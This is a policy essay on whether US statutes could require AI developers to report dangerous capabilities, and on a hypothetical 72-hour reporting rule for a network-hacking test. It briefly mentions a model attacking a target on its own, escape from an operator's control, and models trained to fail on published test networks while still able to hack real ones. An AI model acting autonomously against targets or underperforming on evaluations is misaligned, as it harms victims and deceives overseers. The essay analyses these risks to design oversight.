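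Securities law might lead a developer to disclose a claim of AGI sooner than a dangerous capability. Investors would care about AGI if it promised large profits, but they might not care much about a bioweapons capability that the developer had found in testing and blocked. Any disclosure would also be public, so the developer would have good reason to omit the technical details that a security agency most needed.

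### Could the law define AGI anyway?

Supporters of a legal definition can fairly reply that the law often relies on vague terms. Courts decide whether a driver was careless without an exact formula for carelessness. An expert panel could apply a broad definition of AGI similarly, and the two superintelligence bills show that legislators can draft one. A fixed definition might also stop people from changing what counts as AGI. Forrester, a consultancy that thinks a low grade of AGI has arrived, complains that independent critics keep doing this. It notes that Marcus helped write one definition of AGI and then turned to his bet, which includes some tasks that look more like superintelligence.

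A better argument is that a general category might catch dangers nobody thought to list. A developer that tested only for hacking and weapons could miss a model's ability to commit large-scale fraud. Officials would also want to know about a model that could do nearly everything a skilled person can, even if it crossed no specific danger threshold, because it might affect employment or military planning.

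The Hawley and Blumenthal bill addresses this concern without making superintelligence a trigger. Its duties fall on anyone developing a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that did not comply could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would then help Congress assess whether AI systems might reach superintelligence. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, supports the bill partly because it would help the government keep up with a fast-changing technology. The bill had not moved beyond its first committee referral by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025).

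The bill's approach seems sensible because it leaves superintelligence for officials to study and bases a company's duties on something the company can check itself. Specific capability thresholds, such as the cyber threshold for covered frontier models, could improve on the operation count because they cover the abilities that make people worry about AGI. A law could name hacking, help with weapons, AI research without human involvement and escape from an operator's control, and attach a different response to each.

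Testers would still argue about harnesses, since the set-up affects the results of a hacking test just as it affects the results of a puzzle. But they would be arguing about one ability at a time, and the agency would know why it wanted the answer. No list of abilities would ever be complete, so a government worried about the gaps could also require developers to report any other serious danger they find. Developers could do this without deciding what intelligence is.

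## Could existing powers be extended to capability thresholds, and should they be?

A president who wanted developers to report dangerous capabilities in their models could try four existing statutes: the Defense Production Act (DPA), the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and CIRCIA. The DPA comes closest. It would probably support a demand for test results a company already has, but it is a doubtful basis for making a company run tests. It also expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. A lasting duty to test and report would need a new law, and there is a good case for a narrow one.

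*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal survey from the Institute for Law & AI, examined whether the government could track and license frontier models without new legislation. Its short answer was "no". Reporting is the least demanding part of such a system, so whether existing powers could support reporting alone is a closer question.

### The Defense Production Act

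The DPA's survey power is in section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The president may "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Commerce could extend reporting to capabilities by reissuing its 2024 proposal with a test result as the trigger instead of compute.

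The government would start from the definition of national defence in the Defense Production Act (DPA), which the Congressional Research Service notes includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". A model that can shut down a power grid is plainly relevant to that protection. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, counts the DPA among the powers the White House could use on AI. The Institute for Law & AI considers two common objections legally dubious, namely that the DPA is only about production and that AI is not a national emergency.

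A developer's best reply is that reports on dangerous capabilities don't serve the purpose of section 705. The section covers information that helps to administer the rest of the Act, which mostly lets the government put its own orders first and finance suppliers. It expressly covers studies of the industrial base's "capabilities", but there the word means what industry can supply to the military. A report that a model can break into hospital computer systems is about what a product could do to other people.

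Past practice also slightly favors the developer. BIS has usually conducted one-time surveys, and before 2024 it had last assessed the AI industry in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI. President George H.W. Bush complained in 1992 that using the power in peacetime would intrude on businesses. His remark does not bind a court, but it suggests that a permanent reporting duty would be unusual.

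Before using section 705, the government must also make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A developer that had given its model to the NSA under the voluntary framework could therefore argue that Commerce should ask the NSA for the results.

The larger gap is testing, because the power covers information, records and inspections, and none of these obviously includes an order to run an experiment. The government could argue that a model's weights are property and that the only useful way to inspect them is to run the model. That reading is imaginative but fairly sensible, since looking at the weights reveals almost nothing about what the model can do.

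If Congress lets the DPA lapse, the government might still claim the power in section 705 until December 2028, because the section applies while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the Act's expiry clause also ends section 705, and it would be hard to show that a report helps to administer an Act that has mostly expired. The government could instead use a nearly identical power in the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, but that power serves several chapters of defence-industry law, and the government would have to connect the reports to them.

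H.R. 7688, the bill to renew the DPA until 2031, would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would make it easier to justify reports about biological weapons. Critics want Congress to restrict the Act instead. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties have used the Act to intervene in the economy under an "ever-expanding definition" of national defence. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* proposes that Congress approve each new interpretation of the Act, which would prevent a president from introducing capability reports without Congress.

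### Export controls, emergency powers and CIRCIA

Under the Export Control Reform Act, Commerce would need to add a control-list entry for models above a stated level of ability, with a licence exception for developers that file a report. Encryption exporters already have a similar arrangement. Purely domestic use would not trigger the control, but giving the weights to foreign staff probably would, so Commerce could reach some models that are never released to customers. A developer could avoid the control by keeping the weights from its foreign staff, though this would be burdensome.

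IEEPA lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a national emergency and, unlike the other emergency powers, expressly mentions reports. According to the text on OpenJurist, the president may require complete information about a covered transaction, under oath, "either before, during, or after" it. Selling model access to foreign customers is such a transaction, so an order could require a developer to report its test results before offering them a new model. Biden's cloud proposal relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015, and a threshold based on hacking capability would fit the same emergency fairly well.

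IEEPA is hard to apply because it requires both a foreign transaction and a threat that comes largely from abroad, and a model being tested in San Francisco may involve neither. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify. A Lawfare article considered whether the president could use IEEPA, the Communications Act of 1934 or the DPA to make developers submit models for vetting, and dismissed the first two fairly quickly. A reporting requirement would fit IEEPA more easily than vetting, but only for models with foreign users.

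CIRCIA is the weakest candidate for extension of the four. Its reporting duty depends on an actual incident, so Congress would have to add a separate duty to cover a model that nobody has stolen or misused.

### How judges would read these statutes

Until 2024, courts often accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. If CISA stretched "incident" to cover a test result, it therefore could not expect a court to defer.

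*Loper Bright* matters less for the DPA, because it allows Congress to expressly leave a matter to the executive's discretion, and section 705 does so. A judge would still decide where that discretion ends. The decision also rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, most of which does not apply to export controls. But a judge hearing a prosecution under export law would still have to decide what the law meant.

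A second limit is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under it, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. BIS expected its 2024 proposal to take 5,000 hours a year across the whole industry. Even at $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million a year, which is small for a rule of vast economic significance.

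A developer would answer that the Court is also suspicious when an agency finds a new power in an old statute, particularly if Congress has considered similar measures and not passed them. Both points apply to the DPA. The bills now before Congress could therefore weaken the legal position of a president who acted without waiting for them. The doctrine probably would not block a simple reporting requirement, but it would be a much greater threat to a rule that barred a developer from releasing its model until officials had approved the report.

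The Court showed in February 2026 that it will limit emergency powers as well, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to regulate imports does not include tariffs. A reporting order would be safer because IEEPA mentions reports but not tariffs.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can make companies say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require purely factual and uncontroversial statements in advertising, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not too burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising.

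In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of two state laws on these grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, social media companies would have had to report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, online businesses would have had to assess in writing whether their products might expose children to harmful material. The court objected in both cases that the companies had to give opinions on contested subjects. It blocked the requirement in the second case even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential.

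These cases favour a named test over a general assessment of danger. "The model took over the test network in six of 20 attempts" is a fact, while "the model poses a catastrophic risk" is much closer to an opinion. A duty to report any other serious danger would be useful for filling gaps, but it would be the part most open to challenge.

Requiring developers to report before publishing is riskier still. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that in the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. It thinks the government has a better argument for restricting model weights, because people cannot read them the way they read source code. Requiring a report after a test, with no effect on when the developer may publish, would mostly avoid the question of whether the government may restrict publication.

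### Contracts, consumer law and voluntary agreements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to give it confidential information for an industry study without accusing them of anything, and this power does not expire. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order for reports and took a broad view of the government's right to ask companies questions. The FTC could therefore ask every large developer for its cyber test results. But the agency mainly protects consumers, and a periodic study is poorly suited to a warning that officials need within days.

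The president can also put reporting clauses into government contracts. Federal contracts for refrigerators already require reporting on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Institute for Law & AI expects courts to uphold AI safety conditions because the conditions need only a reasonably close link to efficient government purchasing. That may be optimistic, since courts blocked President Biden's attempt to use the same power to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees. Even if courts upheld the clause, a developer could avoid it by giving up federal business.

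Another section of the DPA, which does not expire with the rest, lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Developers that chose to join such an agreement could tell each other about dangerous capabilities without fear that a court would treat their cooperation as a cartel.

### The case for a duty

Supporters' simplest argument is that reporting would give defenders early warning. According to Lawfare, developers increasingly know what their models can do "weeks or months" before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare. If a hospital group needs 30 days to update all its computers, a warning three days before a model's release would help little, but a report after the first successful test might give it enough time.

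*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader version of this argument, proposing that developers share safety-critical information with other companies and civil society as well as government. Developers could then manage risks with better information, and legislators could write more targeted rules. The second benefit matters here because legislators keep using compute thresholds partly for lack of a better measure.

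The best reason for a reporting duty is that some models are never released. Most existing disclosures depend on a release, but an internal model can be stolen or can attack someone by itself, as OpenAI's research model helped to do at Hugging Face. A trigger based on a test result would apply equally to internal models and commercial products.

A reporting duty would also treat competitors equally, so a candid developer would no longer look worse than its silent rivals. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Its motives may be mixed, since a single federal law could also replace several state laws, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

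### The case against, and some replies

One fair objection is that the reports would be secret, so the public would have to trust that officials had read them and acted sensibly. Another is that spies would want to steal a government file on every model's most dangerous abilities. Publishing totals, such as how many developers passed the test each quarter, would partly solve the first problem. To address the second, the report could leave out how an attack works and describe only the result. The DPA already makes it a crime for an official to wilfully disclose confidential survey answers.

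Weak tests are a more serious problem. A model can fail by chance or because its testers gave it poor tools, and a model that passes may do worse against a real defender who is watching the network. But the consequences of an error depend on the result's legal effect. A misleading test could do great harm if a model that failed were treated as safe to sell. If passing only starts a conversation with officials, a false alarm wastes a few days of work.

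Requiring companies to test their models would meet most of the objection that they will avoid looking for capabilities they must report, particularly if the law punished concealing a capability rather than having one. But a company that expects its report to lead to an export ban would still want its model to score low.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective but needs the government's involvement. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the voluntary channels, which are more flexible. It is a less persuasive argument for relying on them to obtain the most important fact about a model's hacking ability, which officials need from every developer, including the uncooperative ones.

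The burden on leading developers is a weak objection to a reporting requirement, because they already test their models for hacking capabilities. The harder task would fall to the short-staffed agencies, which would have to interpret the results and warn the right hospital or power company.

The strongest objection is to stretching old statutes, and it applies mainly to how reporting would be required, rather than to reporting itself. If a president can use a law about military supplies to demand a model's scores on hacking tests, the next president can try to use it to decide who may train a model. The National Taxpayers Union adds that investors cannot plan around a power whose limits depend on the president's interpretation. Supporters can answer that a modest report under the DPA is better than nothing while Congress argues. That might justify a short-lived survey, but a permanent duty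 to report should come from Congress, which could also require developers to run the tests.

### What Washington is considering

The Super Intelligence Force is studying mandatory reporting, but its chairman, Jay Clayton, has talked mainly about incidents. He wants companies to report promptly when their systems cause harm, and said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk. That statement does not cover a model that has hacked only a replica. Scott Kupor came slightly closer to a capability duty, saying that developers must test their products before release and that officials should be able to pursue enforcement, MeriTalk reported. But he referred to existing product-liability law and proposed no rule about what the tests must measure.

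Of the bills in Congress, Rep. Trahan's new outline of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a capability trigger because it includes disclosures about AI that builds AI, although the trigger would be how a company uses its models rather than what the models can do. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would go well beyond a report by letting officials test the model themselves, so they would depend much less on the developer's honesty. The Sanders and Casar ban would require someone to assess capabilities, but it goes much further than a simple notification requirement.

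None of these is law. A short reporting clause could also go into the annual defence act. Leaders in Congress were still trying to finish that act and the other year-end bills, according to Legal 500. Last year's act included the new rules on investment in Chinese technology, so adding such a clause would not be unusual, but very little time is left in the session.

### A 72-hour rule for one hacking test

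Suppose Congress started with a single capability. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would build a replica of a medium-sized company's network, fix the tools, time and computing power available to the model, and publish the pass mark. The hypothetical rule below fills in the six parts of a reporting duty.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Any company that, with its affiliates, used more than 10²⁶ operations on training in the past year |
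| Trigger | The model takes full control of the network, without human help, in at least 3 of 20 attempts |
| Contents | The score, the set-up, whether safeguards were on, who can use the model and how the company guards its weights |
| Recipient | CAISSI, which passes warnings to the NSA and CISA |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the last attempt, with a fuller account after 15 days |
| Penalty | Up to $100,000 for each day of delay, and more for hiding or falsifying a result |

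A developer would have to run the test before giving a new model to staff outside the team that built it, and every three months after that. If a test ended at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 with six successes, the first report would be due at noon on Thursday. If the company planned to release the model on 1 June, officials would have almost three months to prepare. Under the 2024 BIS proposal, they might have waited four months to receive the result.

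The president could perhaps create the reporting duty under the DPA, but the maximum fine would be $10,000. The testing duty and the larger penalties would need an Act of Congress. The rule also could not simply use the classified cyber threshold from the June executive order, because a court is unlikely to let the government punish a company over a threshold it was never shown. Officials would at least have to tell each developer what the threshold was.

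The pass mark of three in 20 is less precise than it looks. If each attempt is independent, the chance of passing depends on the model's true success rate as follows:

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of at least 3 successes in 20 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 15% | 60% |
| 30% | 96% |

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would therefore usually fall outside the duty. Yet an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts without getting caught would have a more than 99 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Lowering the pass mark would catch more of these models, but it would also lead to more reports about weak ones.

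Lucky passes would also penalise developers that test often. If a company tested ten successive versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 54 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a rival that tested one such version once. The rule could ask for a second set of 20 attempts and require the company to report both scores, so that officials could recognise a lucky pass.

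### Ways around the rule

The easiest way to game the test is to stop after two successes, so the rule would have to require companies to finish all 20 attempts and keep the records. A developer could also train its model to refuse or fail in networks that resemble the published replica, while leaving it able to attack real ones. CAISSI could check for this by running some models on a second network that it never publishes, but it would need access to the models and enough staff.

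A model that gained the ability the day after a test could also go unreported for three months. Testing every week would shorten the delay, but it would cost more and produce more passes by chance.

Some developers would fall outside the rule. Counting a company's training over a year stops it from evading the threshold by splitting one large run into two small ones, but it does not catch an efficient developer like DeepSeek, and American law would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company anyway. A small American firm could also download a published model and improve its hacking ability without approaching 10²⁶ operations. Congress could let CAISSI designate such companies individually, as the European Commission can designate models below its compute threshold, but CAISSI would first have to hear about them from someone else.

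A developer might also sell a model that scores below the threshold on its own but above it when a customer connects it to specialised hacking software. The developer would have followed the rule, and the customer would have no duty to report. Extending the duty to anyone who improves a model's score would close this gap, but it would also cover thousands of security firms whose business is such work.

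Even if nobody cheated, the test would become less useful as models improved. If their hacking ability rose as fast as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did in 2026, every frontier model might soon pass, and CAISSI would receive an almost identical email about each one. Congress should therefore let CAISSI choose the network and pass mark, and require it to review both at least twice a year.
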